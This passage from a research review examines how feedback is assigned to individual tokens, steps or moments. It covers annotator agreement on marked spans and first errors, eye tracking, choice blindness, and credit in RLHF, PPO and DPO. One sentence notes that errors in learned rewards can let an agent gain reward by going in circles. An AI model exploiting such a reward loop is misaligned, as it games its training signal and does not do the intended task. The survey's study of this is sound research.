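The experiment provides less evidence about timing. The 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Kim replayed their earlier brain responses in two-second segments already lined up with known events. The program had to determine whether a segment contained an error response, but not when the person had reacted or to which movement.

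Outside the laboratory, errors may also be rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one robot movement in ten is an error, and the program correctly classifies 80% of responses to errors and 80% of responses to correct movements. Out of 1,000 movements, it would flag 80 of the 100 errors and 180 of the 900 correct movements, so only about 31% of its flags would be right.

A strong response may also mean surprise instead of disapproval. Poole and Lee describe another brain response, about 300 milliseconds after an event, that is larger when the event is rarer. It overlaps with the later peak of the error response. If a robot finds an unusually clever way around an obstacle, a program might classify the viewer's surprise as disapproval and train the robot not to do the same thing again.

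When several things happen at once, even precise timing may not show which one the viewer reacted to. Suppose a robot tilts a full cup just as its elbow brushes a lamp. A brain response half a second later suggests that the viewer noticed something, but it would look much the same whether the cup or the lamp worried them. The system could pause and ask, but the viewer would then be giving ordinary feedback again.

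## Human labels on spans and steps of language model output

When people mark the words they object to in a finished answer, the algorithm doesn't have to allow for reaction time or guess how far they had read. But the words they mark may not be what caused their reaction. They may have disliked the answer's tone and then found a wrong date to justify it, or marked a calculation that went wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Comparing marks that several people made independently on the same text gives some idea of how reliably people locate faults.

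### Marking what people like and dislike

For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four people mark answers that a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave to deliberately hard questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. The annotators read two answers, highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. They produced 277 annotated answers with 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. The highlights average about 80 words each (about 115,000 in total), so many must cover several sentences.

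All four annotators marked the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa = 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons.

Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often people would agree if they gave their usual mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators preferred the first answer half the time, they would agree on half of the pairs by chance, so a kappa of 0.47 would mean they agreed on about 74%. Under a common guideline, which *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) reproduces, values from 0.4 to 0.6 count as moderate, though how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose.

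Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people checked records of AI agents for 17 kinds of error. They agreed on 86.8% of their judgments, but kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 75%, which two people would reach if each reported an error at random about 15% of the time.

CH-Wang and colleagues reply that low agreement on spans doesn't mean their annotators disagreed. The annotators didn't have to mark everything good or bad, so a person might leave a span unmarked and still accept someone else's mark on it. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by showing each annotator the others' marks. Unmarked text is therefore ambiguous, like silence in live feedback, and an algorithm shouldn't treat it as approved.

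The marks were useful for training. The researchers had the model rewrite each answer, fixing one disliked span at a time, and then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges compared this model's answers to 40 new prompts with those of several other models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which score competitors by their wins and losses. The model trained on rewrites got 1634, and one trained only on the annotators' choices of the better answer got 1465. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first model would win about 73% of comparisons with the second, although the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The rewrites also provided more training examples, but when the researchers cut the number to match the other method, the model trained on rewrites still got 1620.

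This gain doesn't show that annotators marked what they were reacting to, because the model could edit beyond the marked words, and revising its own answers might help wherever the marks are. Rewrites based on randomly placed marks would be a good comparison. The researchers also note that they can't be sure every rewrite was an improvement.

Marking took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. The researchers say this is because choosing already requires careful reading and some thought about what is wrong with each answer.

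### Different boundaries or different faults

Suppose an answer includes the sentence "The museum opened in 1987 and is free on Sundays", and the year is wrong. One annotator marks "1987" and another marks the whole sentence because of the year. A third marks "free on Sundays" because the museum charges on Sundays too. The first two found the same error and the third found a different one, but an exact-match test would count all three as disagreeing.

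Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, explain that ordinary kappa doesn't suit this kind of marking, because it requires a fixed list of items to label, while annotators decide for themselves how many spans to mark and where. One alternative is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap. The year is one word of a ten-word sentence. All of the first annotator's mark lies within the second's, but only a tenth of the second's lies within the first's. If we count words, F1 is:

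F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18

The first and third annotators get 0. An overlap score can therefore distinguish the two situations, but it is still low for annotators who agree completely about the fault.

Kasner and colleagues also calculate F1 in two ways. The soft version counts any overlap between two people's marks, and the hard version counts overlap only if both people chose the same category of fault. A large difference between the two scores means people often marked the same place for different reasons. The second and third annotators would be an example, since their marks overlap on "free on Sundays" but they object to different facts.

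In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026) measured annotators' agreement on faults in the parts of research papers that discuss earlier work. They used F1 to judge whether annotators found the same problem, and token-level kappa to judge whether they agreed on how far it extended.

| Fault | Overlap between spans (F1) | Agreement on each token (kappa) |
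|---|---|---|
| Citation format | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Claim without a source | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Unclear connection between cited works | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| No link to the author's own argument | 0.37 | 0.43 |

For unclear connections, annotators mostly found the same problems but drew different boundaries around them, as you might expect when the problem is how several sentences fit together. For citation format it was the other way round, possibly because some people marked a row of bad citations as one span and others marked each citation separately. However, the annotators shared only ten documents. At the full dataset's average rate, those would contain about three unclear connections, so one more or fewer shared mark could have changed the score a lot.

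Another way to deal with missing marks is to require a judgment on everything. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators judged every step of each answer. Agreement on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 95.0% to 99.9%, and Krippendorff's alpha from 0.726 to 0.990. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

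Even so, annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the answers, because they have more chances to disagree when an answer has many steps. They also sometimes disagreed about why a step was unsound, giving the same reason for 82% of the 910 steps that both called unsound.

### Marking the first error

Annotators of step-by-step reasoning usually mark only the first error, which avoids having to decide how to label the steps after it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give the example of a solution that calculates x as 2 when it should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so it's unclear whether to call them correct.

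Finding the first error is still hard. Zheng and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics label language models' solutions, and gave them the correct solutions for reference. Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions.

The first three experts agreed on 80% to 96% of the kept solutions that had no errors. On kept solutions with an error, they agreed 67% of the time for grade-school problems but only 48% of the time for the hardest competition problems. Including the discarded solutions, they agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they labeled.

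Newer results from a harder subject follow the same pattern. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six people saw worked examples and a training video, then labeled 18 solutions that the leading models of spring 2026 wrote for very difficult physics questions. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
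| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% |
| The same, counting neighboring steps as agreement | 64.3% |

In about a fifth of the comparisons, annotators differed by a single step, possibly because they drew the boundary of one mistake differently, but that can't explain the other 36%. An algorithm that penalized the step one annotator marked would often penalize a step that another annotator accepted.

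Annotators disagreed most often about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it. Some counted this as an error and others didn't. Yeadon and colleagues decided that it is an error only if the model says something false along the way. *TrajAudit* (2026) similarly counts a coding agent's mistaken idea as an error only once the agent has settled on it. So part of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, and clearer ones might reduce it.

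In the main study, physicists labeled most of the solutions, and two language models, working independently of the physicists, labeled all of them by debating each one. When the physicists and the models both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.43.

Everyday instructions pose a further problem because the fault may be an omission. For *How2Everything* (2026), three people checked 200 sets of instructions written by language models, on subjects such as cooking and legal procedures. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.593 on whether the instructions had a serious fault and 0.307 on where the first one was. One of the paper's examples explains how to sell a share in an apartment but leaves out the 30 days that the seller must give the other owners to respond. No words in the text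 are wrong, so one person could mark the step before the gap and another the step after it.

Researchers can raise agreement by letting annotators see each other's work. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people marked the first faulty step, and those who disagreed then saw the others' labels and reasons. The researchers discarded about 15% of items overall, half as many as for *ProcessBench*. But agreement reached this way doesn't show that the annotators would have noticed the same fault on their own.

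### Where an agent's failure begins

Records of AI agents at work are harder to label, because an error may stay hidden for many steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. They labeled the step with the error that eventually caused the failure and the step where something first visibly went wrong. The median step was 7 for the error and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble.

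In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the silence as success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. A reviewer who marked where the run looked wrong would mark step 23, although the agent could have avoided the failure by checking its location at step 2.

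Two people labeled each of these runs and agreed with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. But both worked from the same labels and supporting evidence drafted by a language model, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestion.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer programs, annotators mark the step that caused the failure and the step at which the agent first acknowledges that it has failed, so the gap between the two is recorded directly. The reported kappas, 0.77 to 0.88, measure agreement on whether the agent completed the task, which is easier to judge than where it went wrong.

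A failed run also usually contains several errors, so people have to decide which one caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 7.6 errors per run across 50 failed runs, counting only errors that all three annotators had marked. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that hadn't caused the failure. The paper defines the critical error as the earliest one whose correction would have let the task succeed, assuming the agent did everything right afterwards.

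One of their examples shows how much the choice of rule matters. A customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking and upgrade to business class if that costs no more than $200. At step 9, the agent searches for flights without applying the customer's preferred times, but still finds a suitable one. At step 25, it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires both flights to be in the same class. From step 27 on, payments fail, and the agent keeps trying other ways to pay until it transfers the customer to a person.

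A reviewer marking the first error would choose step 9, while one marking the critical error would choose step 25. A frustrated customer might blame the failed payments, much as people in the experiments on delayed effects blamed a more recent event. All three would mark a real problem, but training the agent on the customer's mark might only teach it to handle payments differently.

Qi and colleagues report high agreement on the critical error, with a kappa of 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 for 86 coding runs, which were about four times as long. But the annotators had seen suggestions from three language models and details of why each run had failed. Each model's choice matched the final label in only 31% to 56% of the coding runs, so the suggestions didn't determine the labels, but they may still have narrowed the annotators' choices.

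The researchers had also started with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed on 66.7% of the remaining runs, or about 52% of all 110.

The three annotators who looked for every error in the 50 runs reached a kappa of only 0.538 on which steps contained errors, and 0.378 on what happened to each error afterwards, such as whether the agent repaired it. Judging an error's consequences seems to be harder than spotting it, which supports the decision by Yeadon and colleagues to label the first false step rather than the most damaging one.

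High agreement can also come from selecting easy cases. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, reports that two people agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time, but the researchers chose the sample from cases where two language models already agreed.

Some datasets now rely mainly on models for these labels. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models each chose the step that had caused a failure, and people reviewed only the cases without a majority. The models that returned a usable answer all agreed on 766 of 1,496 runs (51%). Model labeling is cheaper than human labeling and may be accurate enough for finding faults in agents, but it can't show what a human evaluator would have reacted to.

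### What people look at while they judge

Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to explain themselves. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they rated and compared chatbot answers. Participants' eyes stopped on only about half of the words. On average, participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to tell from a single reading which answer a person disliked.

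The researchers also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from an existing dataset, so a participant whose eyes they tracked might have preferred the rejected answer. When they used only answers on which all their own participants agreed, the difference was about the same.

People look longer at some words for reasons unrelated to their opinion. In this study, reading time rose with word length (correlation 0.43). Someone might spend longer on "immunosuppressant" than on "wrong" in the same sentence, even if "wrong" is the word that annoyed them.

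A cheaper method is to blur the text and have people reveal it with the mouse as they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used this with 300 people, who compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In one example, a chatbot asked for ways to flavor beef patties remarked that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on this strange claim and then chose that answer as the better one, so a long look doesn't necessarily mean disapproval. An algorithm would have penalized the phrase if it treated long looks as disapproval, or taught the model to say more such things if it treated them as approval.

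People reread the answer they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. The researchers suggest that people were checking their choice before submitting it. If so, much of the extra attention came after the decision and can't have caused it.

Agreement between annotators also didn't seem to come from dwelling on the same words. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had dwelt on by the number at least one had dwelt on. The average was 0.16 for pairs who preferred the same answer and 0.13 for pairs who didn't. Two people who each dwelt on a random 28% of the words would also score about 0.16.

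Reading data is more useful for ruling out possible causes of a verdict. Annotators often skipped the ends of answers, missing about 22 words on average in answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose. If someone never reached the last paragraph, nothing in it can have caused their verdict. The same reasoning doesn't work for single words, because readers can take in short or predictable words without looking straight at them.

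Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested how well mouse movements and gaze data from ordinary webcams predict which answer people prefer. Fifty-nine online workers asked chatbots questions while software estimated where on the screen they were looking. A program that read only the questions and answers predicted people's choices correctly about 55% of the time, and one that used gaze and mouse data was correct 64% of the time. The 64% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the comparisons they then used to test the program. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

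Most of the benefit came from the mouse data. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy only from 64% to 63%. When the researchers used the predictions to train language models, those from mouse data alone improved the models' answers more than those from mouse and gaze data together. The researchers suspect that the training picked up noise in the gaze data.

Workers in the webcam study spent more time on answers they liked, while people in the laboratory study spent longer on answers they rejected. Both findings can be true because the webcam study looked mainly at total time and the laboratory study measured time per word. For example, someone who reads 100 words of a bad answer at 0.35 seconds each and then gives up spends 35 seconds on it, but they spend 60 seconds reading all 200 words of a good answer at 0.3 seconds each. A program that inferred preferences from reading time would therefore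 get opposite results from the two measures.

Screen layout also affected where people looked. When two answers appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the lines just below the opening of the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand answer faster. A program that inferred reactions from gaze would need to account for these layout effects before interpreting a long look as a reaction to the text.

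### Whether to believe the reasons people give

Psychologists have found that people often give confident explanations for their reactions that can't be right. Asking evaluators why they reacted may therefore be unreliable too, if the cause can't be reliably identified from the text they mark or where they look.

In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One person said they liked the earrings, although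 the face they had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

People seem to have drawn their reasons from the photograph in front of them. Someone asked to explain a low rating with the answer still on the screen could similarly search the text for a fault and report the first one they find. A similar swap could be tried with chatbot answers, where the software shows answer B to an annotator who chose A, presents it as their choice, and asks for the reason. Annotators might notice the swap more often than people did with faces, since they could remember what an answer said, but they might not if both answers made the same main points.

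Lopez-Cardona and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as a reason to record eye movements instead of relying on what people say. In an experiment the paper describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Position could influence annotators comparing two answers in the same way, but de Langis and colleagues checked for this and found no preference for either side.

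Annotators also picked a reason after each choice, from options such as "more helpful" and "more concise". The reason they picked was only weakly related to whether they agreed with the other annotators, and the relationship just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055). With options this broad, two people could choose "more helpful" because of different sentences.

In the procedure used by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators marked spans before they chose the better answer. Their marks are therefore less likely to be justifications for a choice they had already announced, although they may have formed an opinion while reading. But they made about ten marks per pair of answers and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each mark, or about 40 ticks in total, and the whole procedure took only 36 seconds longer than simply choosing. Unless marking saved time on the comparison itself,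 they had less than a second for each tick, so they probably didn't examine closely why each passage had bothered them.

Asking annotators for evidence makes their reasons easier to check. Qi and colleagues required annotators to cite the instruction or result that a step contradicted, and rejected vague remarks such as that the agent seemed off track. The cited evidence confirms that the fault exists, which may be all a developer needs to fix it. But the annotator may have been reacting to something else, since someone annoyed by an agent's rude tone can still cite a real error in its arithmetic.

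A more direct test would be to correct only the passage a person had marked, show the same person the new version some days later, and compare the two ratings. Researchers would also need to correct an unmarked fault in other answers, since people might raise their rating for any improvement. If correcting the marked arithmetic left the rating unchanged but softening the unmarked tone raised it, the tone was the more likely cause of the original rating.

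## Training methods that spread one rating over many tokens

Most human feedback on language models does not mark specific passages. The evaluator reads two finished answers and picks the better one, and the training method determines how that choice applies to each token. The usual approach comes from work on short videos of simulated robots and Atari games.

### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent at work. The contractors chose the better clip or called the two equal. A program learned to predict a reward for every time step so that the rewards would explain these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards.

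The Bradley–Terry model links the rewards to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in clip A, and R(B) is the same for clip B. If the totals differ by 3, the model predicts that people will choose the clip with the higher total 95% of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

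This method needs no delay distribution, because an answer applies to the same two clips however long it takes. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

However, the choice doesn't show which steps in the clip decided it. Suppose an evaluator rejects a 30-step clip in favor of one whose rewards total 0. A reward of −3 for one step and 0 for the rest explains the choice as well as −0.1 for every step, because both add up to −3. As with TAMER's weighted sum, only other clips in which the bad step appears with different steps can distinguish the two explanations.

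The formula also gives every step in a clip equal weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming people don't care when things happen within the clip. The peak–end rule suggests that people do care about timing when they judge long experiences, but they have little to forget when a clip lasts only two seconds.

Comparing single frames would remove the need to divide a rating among several frames, but in the robot tasks it took many more comparisons to get the same results. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip. Longer clips gave the program more information per comparison but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

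Training worked surprisingly well even though the comparisons didn't identify the decisive moment. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

### Judging decisions or totals

In the racing game Enduro, the contractors tended to approve of any progress toward overtaking another car. They seem to have judged what a clip was leading to as well as what happened in it.

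Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a rival model on this idea. They proposed that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the behavior fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, it is:

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the most reward the agent could still collect from that point on. The preference formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the summed reward.

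Their example has two cars near a brick wall. One drives toward the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. The other is about to crash when the clip starts but escapes with a scrape. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible from the start | 10 | 9 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible from the end | −50 | 10 |
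| Regret | 60 | 0 |

The first car has the higher summed reward, since nothing bad has happened to it yet, but the second has lower regret. If people judge by regret, their choice may depend on an event outside the clip, as with feedback on a robot's intentions. Regret is also similar to COACH's advantage, but it is measured against the best behavior instead of the agent's usual behavior.

To test the two models, the researchers taught people online to steer a delivery van around a grid, where it earned money for reaching its destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. Fifty people then made 1,812 choices between short clips. The average error in predicting these choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, so the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and the summed-reward model about 54%. Regret described the choices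 better but left most of the variation unexplained, partly because people could answer "same", which neither model can predict.

With fewer than about 180 choices to learn from, the regret model, which was the better description, led to nearly optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With more choices, both models did so every time. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without them, it had produced worse driving than random moves.

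Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked why the summed-reward model often works in practice if people judge by regret. They showed that the program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and treats that number as a reward. If it learns the numbers perfectly, the best behavior stays the same. Errors can cause trouble when the agent can return to an earlier state, because if the learned rewards around that loop add up to more than zero, the agent can gain reward by going in circles, like the virtual dogs that collected treats in the garden.

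A designer can also change what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, gave some people the summed reward of each clip and others its regret, without telling them to use it. Each group's choices moved toward the number it saw. Training people, ten in each group, to calculate one of the numbers also worked. When they then judged a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate in an unfamiliar game. Changing only the wording of the question had an effect in some settings.

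So the wording and training that evaluators receive partly determine what they judge. Yet when people followed the summed-reward model more closely after training, the program learned comparatively poor rewards from their choices. Making people fit the algorithm's assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee better learning.

### One reward at the last token

For a language model, the whole answer takes the place of the clip and each token is a step. In the classic method, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons and use it to score new answers. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the language model receives this score only at the last token. At earlier tokens, it receives only a separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

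The simplest way to learn from the score is the policy gradient:

change in the model ∝ (R − b) × [g(token 1) + g(token 2) + … + g(last token)]

R is the answer's score, and b is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Each g is the change to the model that would make one token more likely, given the text before it. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75. The g for every token in the answer that scored 0 is then multiplied by −0.75, and the g for every token in the other answers by 0.25.

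Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, notes that two widely used algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, give every token in an answer the same credit in this way. A third, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the final score from the text so far. It credits each token with the change in that estimate:

change = reward now + γ · V(text with the token) − V(text before it)

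Suppose γ is 1 and the estimate is 0.8 before a false claim and 0.3 after it. The claim gets −0.5, and the harmless tokens around it get about 0. PPO usually passes some of this penalty back to earlier tokens, much as COACH's trace does. With a typical decay factor of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places before the drop gets 36% of the penalty.

An accurate estimate would therefore assign most of the blame to roughly the right tokens. But Zhang describes such estimates as notoriously difficult to learn for long texts. The network also estimates the reward model's score, which is a prediction of how a person would rate the text. If the reward model gives lower scores to texts with long sentences, a perfect estimate will drop at those sentences.

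VinePPO, another method in Zhang's survey, doesn't use the second network. It has the model write several continuations from a point in the answer and averages their scores. It beat PPO on mathematics problems, where a program can check each final answer. For tasks that depend on human judgment, a reward model would have to score the continuations, because there would be too many for people to read.

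### One false claim in 300 tokens

Suppose an evaluator rejects a 300-token answer because of one false 12-token claim. If every token gets equal credit, 96% of the weight falls on text the evaluator had no objection to.

Many ratings can correct this. Suppose the model makes the claim in half of its answers to a question, and evaluators rate those answers 0 and the others 1. With a baseline of 0.5, every token in a rejected answer gets −0.5 and every token in an accepted one gets +0.5. If half of the answers open with "Good question", whether or not they go on to make the claim, that opening gets −0.5 about as often as +0.5. Its average is therefore close to zero, while the claim gets −0.5 every time. The opening's average would typically differ from zero by 0.25 over four answers that contain it, and by 0.05 over 100.

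Training doesn't make harmless text after the claim less likely in the long run, for another reason. Once the answer contains the claim, the evaluator will reject it whatever comes next, so training pushes down each possible continuation as often as the model writes it. The probabilities of all next tokens must add up to 1, so these pushes cancel out on average.

More ratings don't help in the same way when a harmless feature usually accompanies the fault. Suppose "Studies show" opens 90% of the answers that contain the claim and 10% of those that don't. The opening then gets −0.5 nine times out of ten and +0.5 once, for an average of −0.4, which is four-fifths of the claim's −0.5. Further ratings of similar answers would leave that average about the same.

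The model might eventually write a response that uses "Studies show" without the false claim, and that response might be approved. But by then the model may have nearly stopped using the phrase, just as the robot might stop lowering its arm.

Accidental credit is harder to average out in longer outputs. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on hard competition problems. Twelve tokens are 0.05% of an answer that long. An AI agent's work on a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

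### The hidden reward in direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it nevertheless contains a reward for every token:

reward of a token = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

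The constant β controls how strongly DPO discourages departures from the original model. With β = 0.1, a token that has become twice as likely has a reward of about 0.07, and one that has become half as likely has a reward of about −0.07. DPO adds up these rewards over each answer and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with the steps of a clip.

Each comparison still gives equal weight to every token of the rejected answer, so the false claim again gets 4% of the weight. Targeting the false claim more accurately requires many comparisons.

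There are signs that a model trained on ratings of whole responses can learn which words mattered. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing a salary of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. A model trained with DPO on verdicts about whole summaries gave noticeably different rewards to the wrong words, while the rewards for the rest barely changed. But the researchers looked at only a few examples, and they call for larger tests. They also inserted the errors themselves, so the example shows that the model can locate a glaring mistake, but not that it can locate whatever an evaluator reacted to.

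The placement of credit also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns how much credit to give each token as training proceeds. Of the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training, only about a third were still in the top 20% at the end, compared with the fifth expected by chance. A developer who used an early version of the model to find the words that people disliked would therefore find largely different words with a later version.

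### Methods that move the credit

Several recent methods keep the verdict on the whole answer but divide it unequally. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) is for models that learn from several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for format. It scores how relevant each token is to each reward and calculates a weight:

weight = (1 − β) + β · (token's relevance / average relevance in the answer)

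Here β is the share of the credit that follows relevance. If β is 0.5 and the 12 tokens of the false claim each have ten times the relevance of each of the other 288, the claim's share of the credit rises from 4% to about 17%. If the relevance scores point to 12 harmless tokens by mistake, the claim still gets about 3.5%, because every token keeps half of its equal share. The method is fairly safe when the scores are wrong, but it leaves most of the credit on harmless text even when they are right.

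*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, so that the parts add up to the original total. The rating of the whole answer still determines whether the parts are positive or negative, so a true sentence in a rejected answer can get a smaller penalty but not a positive reward.

According to Zhang, a method called SCAR divides the credit by contribution, using an older idea from game theory called the Shapley value. A segment's Shapley value is the average difference it makes to the score when segments are added to the answer in every possible order. An exact calculation for ten segments requires scores for 1,024 combinations, so SCAR uses a sample. The person rated only the complete answer, so a model has to provide the other scores.

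Other methods use an automatic check to find the fault. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses judgments of which sentences are true. It stops DPO from penalizing true sentences in the rejected answer and rewarding false ones in the preferred answer. If the false claim is in a 20-token sentence and the rest of the answer is true, the claim gets 60% of the weight on the rejected answer. *BALTO* (2026) has an evaluator program quote the wrong words, then matches them to tokens. When it can't isolate the wrong part, it uses the whole claim.

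These methods suit the example because the fault is a false statement. They would not help if the person had rejected the answer for its condescending tone, since Mask-DPO would not penalize a condescending sentence that was true.

*Text2Grad* (2025) can handle more kinds of fault. It uses GPT-4o to match written criticism to passages in the answer, and about 30% of tokens receive a nonzero reward. The researchers checked whether the passages were exact quotations, and fewer than 2.5% were not. This check catches invented passages, but it can't detect when GPT-4o accurately quotes the wrong passage.

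Models and people often mark different passages. Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between them, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the overlap score for errors marked in summaries was 0.34 between two people and 0.16 between one of them and the model Gemma 3.

The most direct alternative is to start from marks people made. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite one disliked passage at a time, which produced pairs of nearly identical answers. If two answers differ only in the 12-token claim, each token before the claim has the same probability in both, so its effects on the comparison cancel exactly. The effects of the tokens after the claim largely cancel too, which leaves the credit on the claim.

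Such similar pairs can destabilize training, and ordinary DPO sometimes failed badly on them, so the researchers used a related method. Their results suggest that placing feedback precisely wasn't the main benefit. A model trained to prefer a full rewrite, with every disliked passage fixed at once, got an Elo rating of 1612, almost the same as the 1620 of a model trained on an equal number of single fixes.

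| Method | What places the credit | Evidence about the placement or its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | The reward hidden in DPO | A few examples with errors that the researchers inserted |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Relevance scores | Benchmark scores of the trained model |
| *S2T-RLHF* | Shares for sentences, then tokens | The shares add up to the original reward |
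| *Mask-DPO* | Judgments of whether each sentence is true | Factual accuracy of the trained model |
| *BALTO* | An automatic fact-checker | The checker's own verdict on each claim |
| *Text2Grad* | Criticism written by GPT-4o | The passages are exact quotations |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marks that people made | People's comparisons of the trained models' answers |

None of this evidence compares where an algorithm places credit with passages that people marked independently. Better final performance doesn't show that a method credits the right tokens, because a method can improve training by reducing noise or by concentrating credit on fewer tokens, even if they are the wrong ones. A direct test would give each method only the overall verdicts on answers that several people had marked, then measure how much credit fell on the marked words. In the example, any method would have to place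 more than 4% of the credit on those words.

Zhang proposes a stricter standard, in which researchers measure what a token or step contributed by returning to the moment just before it, replacing it, continuing in the same way and comparing the results. Zhang treats the scores of value networks, reward models and other judges as stand-ins until researchers have checked them against such tests. The survey also proves that researchers sometimes can't tell from logs of text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt.

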